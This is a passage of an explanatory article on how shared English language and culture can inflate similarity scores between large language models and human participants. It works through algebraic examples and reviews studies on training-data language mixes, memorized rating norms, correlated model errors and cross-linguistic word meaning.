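# Language background as a confound in comparing large language models with human participants

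## What is being compared when a language model is called human-like?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists compare such models with people, partly to find out how much of human meaning a system can pick up from text. The comparison usually ends in an alignment score: any number saying how closely a model's outputs or internal states match human data, such as the correlation between a model's ratings and people's ratings. ("Alignment" also names the work of making AI systems safe, which is a separate subject.)

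When the score is high, researchers often conclude that the model is human-like. But the model has usually been trained mostly on English text, and the human participants usually speak English.

### What the model has read

A language model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set at random. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text in a stage called pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports 20 trillion tokens for one recent model.

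The result, a base model, is good at continuing text but bad at following requests, so developers train it further on example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the scores are based on human feedback. Raters choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and that model scores the main model's answers. The raters' habits of judgment therefore influence the system, as do those of the people who wrote the training text.

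"Language background" means the mix of languages in a model's training text or, for a person, the languages they know and when they learned them. Developers rarely publish the mix. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 41 releases with downloadable weights and found that only two met their criterion for disclosing language composition. None of the 14 most open releases, those whose makers also share training code and data, met it. Meta's Llama 2 met the criterion, but its successor, Llama 3.1, did not.

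Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the mix of languages in models' training data from the models' output. They had each base model generate 100,000 sequences from only the start-of-text marker, then used a language identifier to measure the proportion of each language. For Llama 2, where Meta had published the real figures, the estimated and reported distributions had a rank correlation of 0.77 or 0.80, depending on the size of the model. Rank correlation checks the order of the languages more than the exact percentages, so the estimates below are approximate.

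| Text | English | Largest other language |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (sampled) | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% |
| Llama 2 (Meta's own figure) | 89.7% | none above 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (estimate) | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% |
| Gemma 3, from Google (estimate) | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% |
| Qwen 3, from China's Alibaba (estimate) | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% |
| LLM-jp-3, from a Japanese project (estimate) | 63.4% | Japanese, 36.4% |

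English is the dominant training language, meaning the one with the largest share, in every row, including those for the Chinese and Japanese models. English is already overrepresented on the web. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts English at 42.1% of Common Crawl pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, and Chinese at 5.6% of pages but 14.3% of speakers. Developers then increase English's share further. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, includes a filter that keeps only web pages a classifier identifies as English.

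Two projects that did publish their proportions show the range. Developers in Germany built Soofi S to be bilingual. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that English web text made up 50.3% of the mixture in its main training phase and German 7.2%, with code, mathematics and other material filling most of the rest. German rose to 15.3% in the next phase. The recipe the developers adapted gave only about 5% to all non-English languages combined. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of the Apertus models set aside roughly 40% of the pretraining text for more than 1,800 non-English languages.

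### Who the people are

Most psychology experiments rely on a convenience sample, meaning whoever is easiest to recruit. For a long time that meant undergraduates. Now it often means members of online panels such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk, where researchers can filter for native English speakers. The filter is sensible by itself, since people who half understand the instructions give noisy answers. Researchers who study models often take their human data from rating norms instead, which are published tables of participants' ratings of words for qualities such as concreteness or pleasantness. Many of the standard tables cover English words.

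Most participants in psychology studies come from societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Concerns about language soon followed concerns about these societies. Majid and Levinson (2010) argued in *WEIRD languages have misled us, too* that researchers had projected assumptions based on English and other familiar languages onto other languages, and had distorted the study of meaning in particular.

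The fullest review is *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science* (Blasi, Henrich and colleagues, 2022). About one person in six speaks some English, one of roughly 7,000 languages, yet in the typical study English-speaking scientists test English speakers in English-speaking countries. In the United States, around 80% of people speak only English at home. The vast majority of eye-tracking research on reading is also on English, although its spelling is unusually irregular. Blasi and colleagues also point to a double standard in paper titles, which have to include the word "Korean" for a finding about Korean speakers but can present a finding about English speakers as one about people in general.

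This matters because English speakers are not typical on some tasks. When asked to recall a list, they remember the last items best, a pattern that memory researchers had built into supposedly universal models. Blasi and colleagues cite work in which speakers of languages like Japanese, where the main word of a phrase comes at its end, remembered the first items best.

Computing research also leans toward Western populations, and the figures are firmer. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) collects the results of earlier audits. At CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, 73% of papers from 2016 to 2020 focused on Western populations. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, the figure was 84% from 2018 to 2022. The imbalance is not inevitable, since only 37% of papers at ICWSM, which covers the web and social media, relied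 solely on Western data.

### Four kinds of comparison

Survey answers are the simplest material to compare. Zhou and colleagues gave five models questions from the World Values Survey, which interviewers have conducted in dozens of countries. One question is whether most people can be trusted or whether one must be very careful. The model picks an option, and the researcher measures how closely its answers match each country's. The researcher also has to choose a prompt language, the language in which the model gets the question. This can differ from the dominant training language, as when a researcher uses Indonesian to question a model trained mostly on English.

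Researchers can compare similarity judgments using representational similarity analysis (RSA). They ask both people and the model how alike two things are, for every pair in a set, and then correlate the two tables of pairwise similarities. This checks whether the items stand in the same relations to each other in both systems, without directly matching a person's "brother" to a model's "brother".

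The three items in this example are older brother, older sister and younger brother. English sorts siblings by sex, while Indonesian, as Blasi and colleagues note, sorts them by whether they are older or younger. The ratings here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pair | English speakers | Indonesian speakers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| older brother, younger brother | 85 | 60 | 80 |
| older brother, older sister | 60 | 85 | 55 |
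| older sister, younger brother | 40 | 40 | 30 |

RSA often uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. For *n* pairs without ties, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two columns. The model's order is the same as the English speakers', so every *d* is 0 and the score is 1. Two pairs swap ranks between the model and the Indonesian speakers, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

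Ogg and Wolmetz (2024), in *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, had OpenAI's models rate the similarity of all 2,211 pairs of 67 words, then compared the results with human ratings from an earlier experiment. GPT-4 scored 0.70 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.46. The paper does not give the human raters' language background, which cannot be inferred from the scores.

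Researchers use reading times to compare a model's word predictions with people's. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it in its context. If a model gives "kite" a probability of 0.8 after "The girl went to the park to fly a", its surprisal is −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.3 bits. "Drone", at a probability of 0.01, has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits. People tend to slow down at improbable words, so surprisal can help predict reading times, which researchers measure by recording eye movements or button presses. The alignment score is how much the predictions improve when researchers add surprisal to simpler predictors such as word length.

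The fourth comparison is between a person's brain activity and a model's internal state. A volunteer listens to a story in a brain scanner, and the model processes the same story. At each word, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers. An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from those numbers, with a separate set of weights for each small region of the brain. The researcher fits the weights on most of the story, predicts activity for the part held back, and correlates the predictions with the measured activity.

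None of these scores can be expected to reach 1, because human data are noisy. The same person gives a slightly different rating on another day, and scanners pick up heartbeats and head movements. The noise ceiling is the highest score that the reliability of the human data allows, and researchers usually estimate it from how well people agree with each other. Suppose the average ratings of two similar groups correlate at 0.81. In the standard theory of measurement, a model that captured the true values perfectly would still correlate with either group's averages at only √0.81, or 0.90. A model scoring 0.63 has reached 70% of that ceiling. If everyone in both groups speaks English, though, a model that reaches the ceiling has matched English speakers as well as their data permit, but we still don't know how well it would match anyone else.

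### The confound

A confound is a factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the result by itself. Here the confound is the language background that the model and the participants have in common. A high alignment score could come from shared representation, which is structure found in the model and in people of any language or culture. Some of the score could also be a shared-culture effect, which arises because the model and the participants draw on the same language or culture. Both explanations predict a good match between an English-trained model and English speakers, so that match cannot show whether the model would also match people in general.

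With the ratings in the sibling table, a study that recruited only English speakers would report a perfect score of 1 and miss the 0.5. It would report the same score if the Indonesian ratings were in the same order as the English ones. Recruiting ten times as many English speakers would make the English ratings more precise but still provide no Indonesian ratings.

It would be a mistake to read this as proof that the match is cultural. Some of it very likely holds everywhere; it would be surprising to find a population that thinks a dog is more like a chair than like a wolf. How large each part is has to come from data on people with other backgrounds, and a single matched pair of model and population supplies none. (How a common background raises the score, in formal terms, is a further question.)

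### Language is not the same as culture

The phrase "shared language or culture" covers two different things, since people can share a language without sharing a culture. Blasi and colleagues report that English is the dominant or official language in more than 75 countries and territories, each with its own political and cultural history. A model can therefore share a language with people in both Lagos and Ohio but be trained on far more text about Ohio. English training text does not represent the English-speaking world evenly. The overview *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the English part of C4, a widely used web corpus, as skewed towards Wikipedia, patents and United States news.

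The reverse case is one society with many languages, such as India. *Chitrakshara* (2026) reports that Indian languages make up around 1% of the Common Crawl web archive, with Hindi at 0.2%, so much of what a model learns about Indian life probably comes from English text. The pattern is similar in Oceania, where *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which labels web text by culture, language and region, counts about 719 million English documents and only 309,000 in the region's other main languages.

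WEIRD populations and English-speaking populations do not match exactly either. Germany is WEIRD, but its main language is German. Japan is educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, but not Western under the classification Zhou and colleagues use.

Still, text in a language carries much of its culture. Takase and Honda compared models on questions asked in Japanese. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 beat Sarashina 2.2, a Japanese model a tenth of its size, on school mathematics by 76.0 to 60.4, but Sarashina scored higher on a quiz about Japan, 68.2 to 49.9. Takase and Honda estimate that Sarashina was trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens of Japanese, and Qwen on 144 billion. This was not a controlled experiment, because different companies trained the two models using different methods, and knowing facts about Japan is different from judging as Japanese people do. But across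 the models they tested, scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese, while scores on the translated general tests rose with total training.

Researchers disagree about whether language and culture can be fully separated. Comparing English speakers across countries varies the culture while holding the language largely fixed, but Blasi and colleagues note that the Englishes of those countries also differ in vocabulary and grammar. They advise asking narrower questions about which aspects of a language go with which aspects of a culture. Translated training text further complicates comparisons with models. For example, the developers of Soofi S added machine translations of English documents because good native German text was scarce. A German speaker shares a language with that model, but some of the model's German training text began as English web pages.

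## How can a shared language or culture raise the similarity score?

In the invented sibling ratings, one model's similarity score was 1 with English speakers and 0.5 with Indonesian speakers. Simple algebra shows how such a gap arises and why it would not appear in a study of English speakers alone.

### A universal part, a cultural part and noise

Any response pattern, such as a group's average ratings of a thousand words, can be treated as the sum of three parts. U is the universal part, the structure that people of any language would show. C is the part specific to a language or culture. The rest is noise from sources such as inattentive raters, chance differences in who took part, or random variation in a model's answers. If the parts are uncorrelated and the ratings are standardized to have a total variance of 1, the three parts' shares of the variance add up to 1.

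The weight of a part in the standardized ratings is its loading, which is the square root of its share. When a model and a group of people have the same C, their correlation is

r = (model's U loading × people's U loading) + (model's C loading × people's C loading)

Noise adds nothing to the score, because the model's noise is unrelated to the people's. If the model's C part is also unrelated to the people's, the second product is zero too. For related languages such as English and German, the second product is multiplied by the correlation between the two C patterns, so it falls between zero and its full value.

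Suppose that in every language people's ratings are 0.5 U, 0.3 C and 0.2 noise. Models A and B are both trained on English. Model A has the same shares as people, while Model B has 0.2 U, 0.6 C and 0.2 noise. For Model B and English speakers, the formula gives √(0.2 × 0.5) + √(0.6 × 0.3), or 0.32 + 0.42.

| | Correlation with English speakers | Correlation with speakers of an unrelated language |
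|---|---|---|
| Another group of English speakers | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The ratings of English speakers and speakers of the other language correlate at only 0.50. Model A therefore predicts English speakers' ratings much better than speakers of the other language do. Model B also does better than they do, although only a fifth of its variance is universal. Even a model with no universal part, just 0.8 C and 0.2 noise, would score 0.49, almost the same as those speakers. It would be strange to conclude from these scores that Model A is more human than an Indonesian speaker.

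The usual correction for noise does not help, because the noise ceiling only allows for variation that a second group would not repeat. A second group of English speakers repeats the English C, so it counts as signal. Two groups of English speakers correlate at 0.80, which puts the ceiling at √0.80, or 0.89. Model A reaches 89% of the ceiling and Model B 83%, and a researcher could fairly describe both as close to the limit of the data. Measured against speakers of the other language, whose ratings are just as reliable, the same models reach 56% and 35% of the ceiling.

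Readers cannot tell from a single score how much of the similarity comes from U and how much from C. If people and the model both had 0.8 U, no C and 0.2 noise, they would also correlate at 0.80, and that score would stay the same in every language.

The shares in this example are invented, and real ones depend on what people are rating. The noise-corrected agreement between the two languages is 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* makes a similar adjustment and reports correlations between English and Japanese speakers of above 0.9 for many emotions, 0.74 for how pleasant an experience was, and roughly zero for how arousing it was.

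### How the cultural part gets in

A shared language raises the similarity score most directly through vocabulary, because languages differ in which meanings share a word. *From Text to Thought*, an article on using language data in psychology, gives the examples of English "funny", which means both humorous and odd, and Russian "ruka", which means both arm and hand. A language model learns about a word from the words around it. In English text, "funny" appears near words about jokes and words about strange smells, so a model trained on that text can place humorous and odd closer together than it would if trained on Russian text. English speakers who rate "funny" also know both senses, which is part of why their ratings will agree with the model's.

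*From Text to Thought* points out that languages often use one word for two concepts because speakers find them similar, so not every case of this is cultural. Everyone's hands are attached to their arms, for example, so a match on that pair may well be U.

The English C may remain even when the prompt language changes. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a guide to producing word ratings with models, cites evidence that some models in effect translate their input into English in their intermediate layers. It also says that developers have designed most tokenizers, which split text into tokens, to work best on English. A model's answer to a question in Russian could therefore still partly reflect English.

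Text also records people's values, manners and stories. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) describes culture as passed from one generation to the next through language, and notes that models tend to perpetuate the biases of their training data. When Zhou and colleagues compared the survey answers of five models with those of people in many countries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the values of WEIRD populations, and the open model BLOOM was furthest from them.

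Some evidence suggests that a shared language does not always raise the similarity score. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) placed models on a map of national values and found that models aimed at Arabic or Chinese users did not move towards those populations. It attributes this more to the instrument, a set of ten survey questions in English, than to the training data. That may be right, but the models are a weak test of the training data because they don't show what a model trained mainly on Arabic or Chinese would do. One of them, AceGPT, got its Arabic text in post-training, after the main training run. The Chinese models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and Takase and Honda estimate that even its successor, Qwen 3, learned from text that was 73% English.

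### Ratings that the model may already have seen

Published rating tables can end up in training text. A model may then produce a human-like rating for "lemon" because it has seen the published one. Conde and colleagues call this a main concern with any model whose training data are secret.

Memorized norms bring in C because a particular group of people supplied the ratings. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) describes the raters behind several widely used English tables. The arousal ratings of 13,915 words, for example, came from 1,827 workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Memorization also copies the noise in the ratings, which ordinary cultural overlap can't do. In the worked example, a model that recited a table perfectly would correlate with it at 1, above the ceiling of 0.89. Its correlation would drop to 0.80 with a new group of English speakers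 and to 0.50 with speakers of an unrelated language.

The best measurements of how often this happens concern questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four well-known English questionnaires about personality, values and morality. When the most informative word of each item was masked, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", the models filled in 39% of the words correctly on average, and GPT-5 filled in 79%. The models also identified almost perfectly which trait each item measured. When told to answer so that it would get a particular score, GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point scale.

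Some of those masked words can be guessed without memorization, and Han and colleagues could not measure how many because they had no model known to be free of contamination. When they gave only the questionnaire's name and the item's number, the average model's reconstruction was no closer to the real item than a short definition of the trait would have been, although GPT-5's was much closer. Memorizing a questionnaire's items and scoring rules is also different from memorizing how people answered. The study makes it more plausible that models have memorized word ratings, but it doesn't show that they have.

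A result from Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026), in *To Words and Beyond*, is consistent with the suspicion that models memorize tables of human ratings, but does not settle it. Earlier work had found that models' ratings agree with people's on qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness. Clark and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini and two open models to estimate how memorable words and sentences are, and compared the estimates with how well native English speakers had recognized them in an experiment. The correlation was essentially zero. Memorization could explain why the models did well in the earlier work but not here, since the sentence data appeared only in 2026. But people's own guesses about which sentences are memorable also correlate at just 0.24 with the measured values. If people know little about which sentences are memorable, text contains little about it for a model to learn.

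Clark and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a quarter of the data (527 words or 625 sentences). On the remaining words, the models now explained 53% to 59% of the variance. Conde and colleagues also used fine-tuning, which raised the rank correlation with English familiarity ratings from 0.8 to 0.9. This kind of fine-tuning is legitimate, but it fits the model to one population's answers, so some of the gain may come from that population's C.

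### Tuning, and participants who ask a chatbot

Tuning can make a model's judgments more like those of the people who supplied the example answers and preferences. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, provide the most direct evidence that tuning matters to alignment scores. They asked 77 open models questions about the similarity of 128 everyday objects, such as "is a lion more like a banjo or a car?", and collected 35,000 judgments per model. They compared the results with a map of concepts derived from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, was the strongest predictor of how closely a model matched the human map, even after they accounted for model size and many other features.

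Tuning may raise the score by adding the raters' culture, or it may make the model better at doing what the question asks, so that its answers contain less noise. A base model whose variance is 0.1 U, 0.3 C and 0.6 noise would correlate with English speakers at 0.52. If tuning removed five-sixths of the noise and left U and C alone, the remaining variance would be one-fifth U, three-fifths C and one-fifth noise. This is the same mix as Model B, which correlates at 0.74. The score would have risen by 0.22 although the amounts of U and C had not changed. Studdiford and colleagues found that models with better scores on a test of instruction-following also matched people better (the correlation was 0.68), which is consistent with the second explanation. They could not examine the effect of training languages, because too few developers document them.

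The last route runs from models into the human data. Online participants can paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers in language technology and related fields, and 44% reported seeing such use in data they had collected. The survey concerned written answers. It does not show what proportion of participants cheat, or whether they do so when they only have to click a number from 1 to 7.

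A modest share of participants submitting a model's ratings as their own would be enough to matter. If one-fifth of the "English speakers" submit Model B's ratings, the correlation between Model B and the group average rises from 0.74 to 0.83. If the same share of speakers of the unrelated language do so, the correlation for that group rises from 0.32 to 0.51, and Model B appears to match them as well as English-speaking humans do. The other routes inflate the score mostly within one language and leave a drop across languages that a careful study could find. This one reduces that drop, so its effect can be mistaken for shared representation.

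### Why agreement among models proves less than it seems to

A researcher who worries that one model is a fluke may test ten. If all ten match the human ratings, the finding looks solid.

Whether agreement is evidence of truth depends on how the agreement came about. Suppose an anthropologist asks villagers yes-or-no questions about local plants without knowing the right answers. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) shows how to estimate each informant's knowledge from agreement alone. If informants *i* and *j* know the answer with probabilities *Dᵢ* and *Dⱼ* and otherwise guess among *L* options, the probability that they give the same answer is *DᵢDⱼ* + (1 − *DᵢDⱼ*)/*L*. After a correction for guessing, their agreement is *DᵢDⱼ*. This is the same product rule as in the U and C model, and here the informants have only the culture's accepted answers in common.

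They tested it on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. Two of the students gave the same answer to 34 questions, an agreement rate of 0.85, or 0.70 when corrected for guessing. If the two knew equally much, each knew √0.70, or 84%, of the answers. Scoring them against the answer key, with the same correction, gave 80% for both. Across the whole group, estimates from agreement correlated with estimates from the key at 0.93.

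The method assumes that informants answer independently and all come from one culture. It recovers the answers that members of that culture consider correct, which may be false or may not hold in other cultures. The students' consensus was wrong on one question because most of them believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

Language models badly violate the independence assumption. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the one-third expected if they picked at random. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, against 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance. But a model from Google and one from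 the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different makers and architectures.

Forecasting allows a rough comparison between models and people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, compared with 2.1 for three people whose errors correlate at 0.2. Combining models also fell short in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best single model got 90.5%.

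Shared training text is a likely reason that language models give similar answers. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. The four models' errors leaned in the same directions, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.98, and on 172 items all four gave the same wrong answer. Fukui attributes this to the web text that all the companies use. However, the companies also use similar architectures and tuning methods, which could also contribute, and the correlations are based on only ten features. Some of the errors are also disputable, since 44% of the unanimous ones concern whether a script had a religious use, but the average correlation was still 0.87 without that feature.

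Models also differ from each other. Kriegmair and Wulff had ten open models rate more than 100,000 English words on 14 scales. On average, 32.1% of the variance in ratings reflected differences between words that the models agreed on, and 16.9% reflected individual models' stable deviations on particular words. These deviations were smallest for how pleasant a word is and largest for whether it is masculine or feminine. So a researcher does learn something by adding models, because their individual quirks average out.

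Averaging many models like Model B, with the same U and C but different noise, averages out the noise but not C. The correlation with English speakers rises from 0.74 to 0.83, and C still accounts for more than half of it. The correlation with speakers of the unrelated language rises only from 0.32 to 0.35. Results from ten models trained on largely the same English web pages are good evidence about what can be learned from those pages.

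### Which claims are in danger

C is useful when a researcher is choosing words for an experiment on English speakers and needs to know which words they find pleasant. The researcher wants to predict English speakers' ratings, including the English part, so a correlation of 0.80 with a fresh sample accurately measures how well the model predicts them. Memorized tables and participants who use chatbots would still be a problem, because they raise the score without making the model any better at predicting new people.

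Such a claim holds only for the people and task it was tested on. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models with an existing study of how people in the United States, Mexico and Chile express emotions towards others, and found only a limited match. It warns against replacing human participants with models. Prompting in Spanish did not guarantee a better fit for the Latin American groups and could make it worse.

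The confound is a bigger problem for claims about human cognition in general. Studdiford and colleagues present their 77-model comparison as a step towards models of "human conceptual representation", and for that purpose only the U term counts. U may be large for lions and banjos, but their score can't show this because it comes from a single human reference map. Even the ranking of models could change with the participants' language. A model with 0.5 U, 0.1 C and 0.4 noise would score 0.67 with English speakers, below Model B's 0.74, but 0.50 with speakers of the unrelated language, above Model B's 0.32. An engineer who used the English ranking to find out what makes models human-like would partly be finding out what makes them similar to English speakers in particular.

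Another claim is that text alone is enough to recover the structure of perception, so that a system with no eyes or tongue can still learn how colours and tastes relate. The usual test data include the Lancaster norms, in which people rate how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of the senses. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) uses these norms and predicts that models will do worse on them because models have no bodies. If a model does well instead, it could have recovered the structure of taste and hearing. But the raters were responding to English words, and English text contains many remarks about sour lemons and loud drums, so the model could also have picked up how English speakers talk about taste and hearing, with the raters drawing on the same habits of speech. To support the stronger claim that the model has recovered the structure of perception, a researcher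 would need human data that depend less on English, such as judgments of actual colours or tastes by people whose languages divide them up differently.

### Is culture really a confound?

A serious objection to this approach is that it treats C as contamination that the researcher should remove to reach the real human mind, when children learn concepts from particular people who speak a particular language. Romney and colleagues begin from the anthropologist Ward Goodenough's view of culture as "what people have to learn as distinct from their biological heritage", and they cite Roy D'Andrade's point that even a desk is a product of culture, because people need shared knowledge to say what it is and how to use it. On this view, a model that has absorbed the C of its training text has learned in a very human way.

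The U and C model partly supports the objection. A model without culture, with 0.8 U and 0.2 noise, would correlate with every population at 0.63. That is higher than a foreigner's 0.50 but well below the 0.80 between members of one community. No actual group of people is like this model. If "human-like" means resembling some real person, the culture-free model is a worse candidate than Model A.

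Whether C is a confound depends on the claim. English C is part of the target if the claim is that a model predicts English speakers. But if a model is claimed to represent the world as humans in general do, English C is a confound because it could produce a high score by itself. This is true even if culture deeply shapes real minds.

The objection suggests a different and arguably more interesting claim, that models acquire a community's concepts from its language much as people do. For that claim, C is the effect under study. Testing it requires more than one English-trained model and one group of English speakers. If the claim is right, a model trained on Korean should pick up Korean C and match Korean speakers better than the English-trained model does, while the English-trained model should better match English speakers. Memorized norms would be a confound here too, since a model that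 had seen a table of Korean ratings would pass the test without having acquired anything from ordinary Korean text.

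## How much do people's own concepts differ from one language to another?

The differences between human groups limit how large the confound can be. In the U and C model, a loading cannot exceed 1, so the shared-culture effect cannot exceed people's own C loading. Researchers can estimate that loading from two correlations, one between groups who share a language and one between groups whose languages are unrelated. The first minus the second is people's C share, and the square root of that share is their C loading (0.55 in the worked example).

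### Comparing words through their neighbours

Testing people in dozens of languages is slow, so most large comparisons use text. A program processes a large body of text in one language and gives each word an embedding, which is a list of a few hundred numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each language's embeddings have their own arbitrary axes, so the numbers for English "dog" can't be compared directly with those for French "chien". As in RSA, researchers can only compare how each word relates to other words in its own language.

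In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 everyday meanings across 41 languages, using embeddings learned from each language's Wikipedia. To compare "beautiful" with French "beau", for example, they found the 100 words on their list closest to "beautiful", translated them, and checked how close the translations were to "beau". "Colourful", "love" and "delicate" had similarities to "beautiful" of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51, but their French equivalents had similarities to "beau" of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. They correlated the two sets of similarities, repeated the procedure starting from "beau", and averaged the two correlations.

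English "beautiful" and French "beau" match poorly. The closest neighbours of "beau" include the words for brother and father, probably because French forms its words for in-laws with "beau". English "Tuesday" and Danish "tirsdag" match well because the closest neighbours of both are the other days of the week.

Even a perfect translation would not score 1, because embeddings are noisy. When Thompson and colleagues compared two sets of English embeddings learned from different texts, the average score was 0.53.

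### Which meanings match best

The table lists the 21 domains that Thompson and colleagues compared. Agreement between languages rises down each column and from left to right, from household words (lowest) to words for quantity (highest).

| Lowest agreement | Middle | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The house | Social and political relations | The physical world |
| Basic actions and technology | The body | Sense perception |
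| Motion | Speech and language | Animals |
| Modern world | Spatial relations | Function words |
| Agriculture and vegetation | Possession | Kinship |
| Clothing and grooming | Food and drink | Time |
| Emotions and values | Cognition | Quantity |

The best-matched words, mostly words for numbers, units of time and close relatives, scored between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. The score for "dog" is about 70% of the English average of 0.53, and the score for "feather" is about 23%. These percentages are rough because the English scores ranged from 0 for "rustle" to 0.98 for "thirty".

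Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning matches across languages, even though everyone can see and touch the things that concrete words name. They suggest that the internal structure of a group of related words matters more. English and Spanish both count in tens, so "five" has to stand in the same relation to "ten" as "cinco" does to "diez". Consistent with this explanation, numbers from 50 up matched less well between languages that construct them differently. French, for example, builds 80 as four twenties.

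Kinship's high position is compatible with the sibling example, because a score based on 100 neighbours hardly changes when a language sorts siblings by age instead of sex. The word list covers languages of northern Eurasia, so the ordering may not hold in Africa, the Americas or the Pacific.

Agreement also depended on which languages Thompson and colleagues compared. It was higher when the speakers lived closer together, when their societies had more in common on 92 non-linguistic traits such as how they get food, and, within the Indo-European family, when the languages were more closely related. Culture, history and geography together explained 36% of the variation. (Related languages are not independent data points, which is known as Galton's problem, so the analysis adjusted for language family and region.)

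Words for time matched well across languages on average, but they matched better between languages whose cultures were similar (a correlation of 0.27). Emotion words matched poorly, and how well they matched had no detectable relationship with overall cultural similarity, so some of the mismatch could be noise.

A newer study also casts doubt on the idea that nature provides the most stable meanings. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic meanings in 81 languages, using embeddings from two multilingual models. The words they group as sociocultural (numerals, colours, time words, properties and actions) agreed more across languages than words for nature and motion. But the average rank correlations were only 0.13 for the sociocultural words and 0.08 for nature and motion in one model, and 0.08 and 0.02 in the other. These are too low to be believable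 estimates of how much speakers agree. Poor embeddings may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues had to drop Javanese because more than half of its words had identical embeddings.

### Concrete words, abstract words and mixed domains

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, reached a different conclusion about concreteness. They sampled 10,000 words, divided them into ten groups from most abstract to most concrete, and compared the distances between words in Wikipedias from 35 languages. These distances were more similar across languages in the more concrete groups, with a correlation of 0.82. Because that correlation is across ten group averages, it shows a regular trend but doesn't show that concreteness explains most of the difference between individual words.

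Lewis and colleagues attribute the disagreement to sampling. They drew words at random and compared every pair, while Thompson and colleagues took everyday words from chosen domains and compared only near neighbours. Both results could be right, because "seven" and "month" are abstract but belong to tightly organized systems, and a random sample contains many more words like "injustice" that do not.

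They also grouped words into clusters such as food, body parts and religion. Distances within a cluster were more similar across languages than distances between clusters. For instance, "earth" may be close to "sun" and "sacred" close to "deity" in two languages, but the distance between astronomy and religion may differ. With ten clusters, the correlations within clusters were only about 0.04 higher on average, though the gap grew when they used more clusters. Studdiford and colleagues asked 77 models whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. That question compares things from different domains, where people's own languages are likely to differ more.

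To check these results, Lewis and colleagues used 38,500 essays that learners from 35 language backgrounds had written for the TOEFL, a test of English. The essays needed no translation, and all responded to the same set of 28 prompts. The same patterns appeared, with a correlation with concreteness of 0.78 and agreement about 0.06 higher within clusters. Essays by people with the same first language also resembled each other more than they resembled other essays. This effect was weaker in high-scoring essays but still present. A study that recruits "fluent English speakers" may still include people with the associations of another language.

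### Describing a word by its senses and uses

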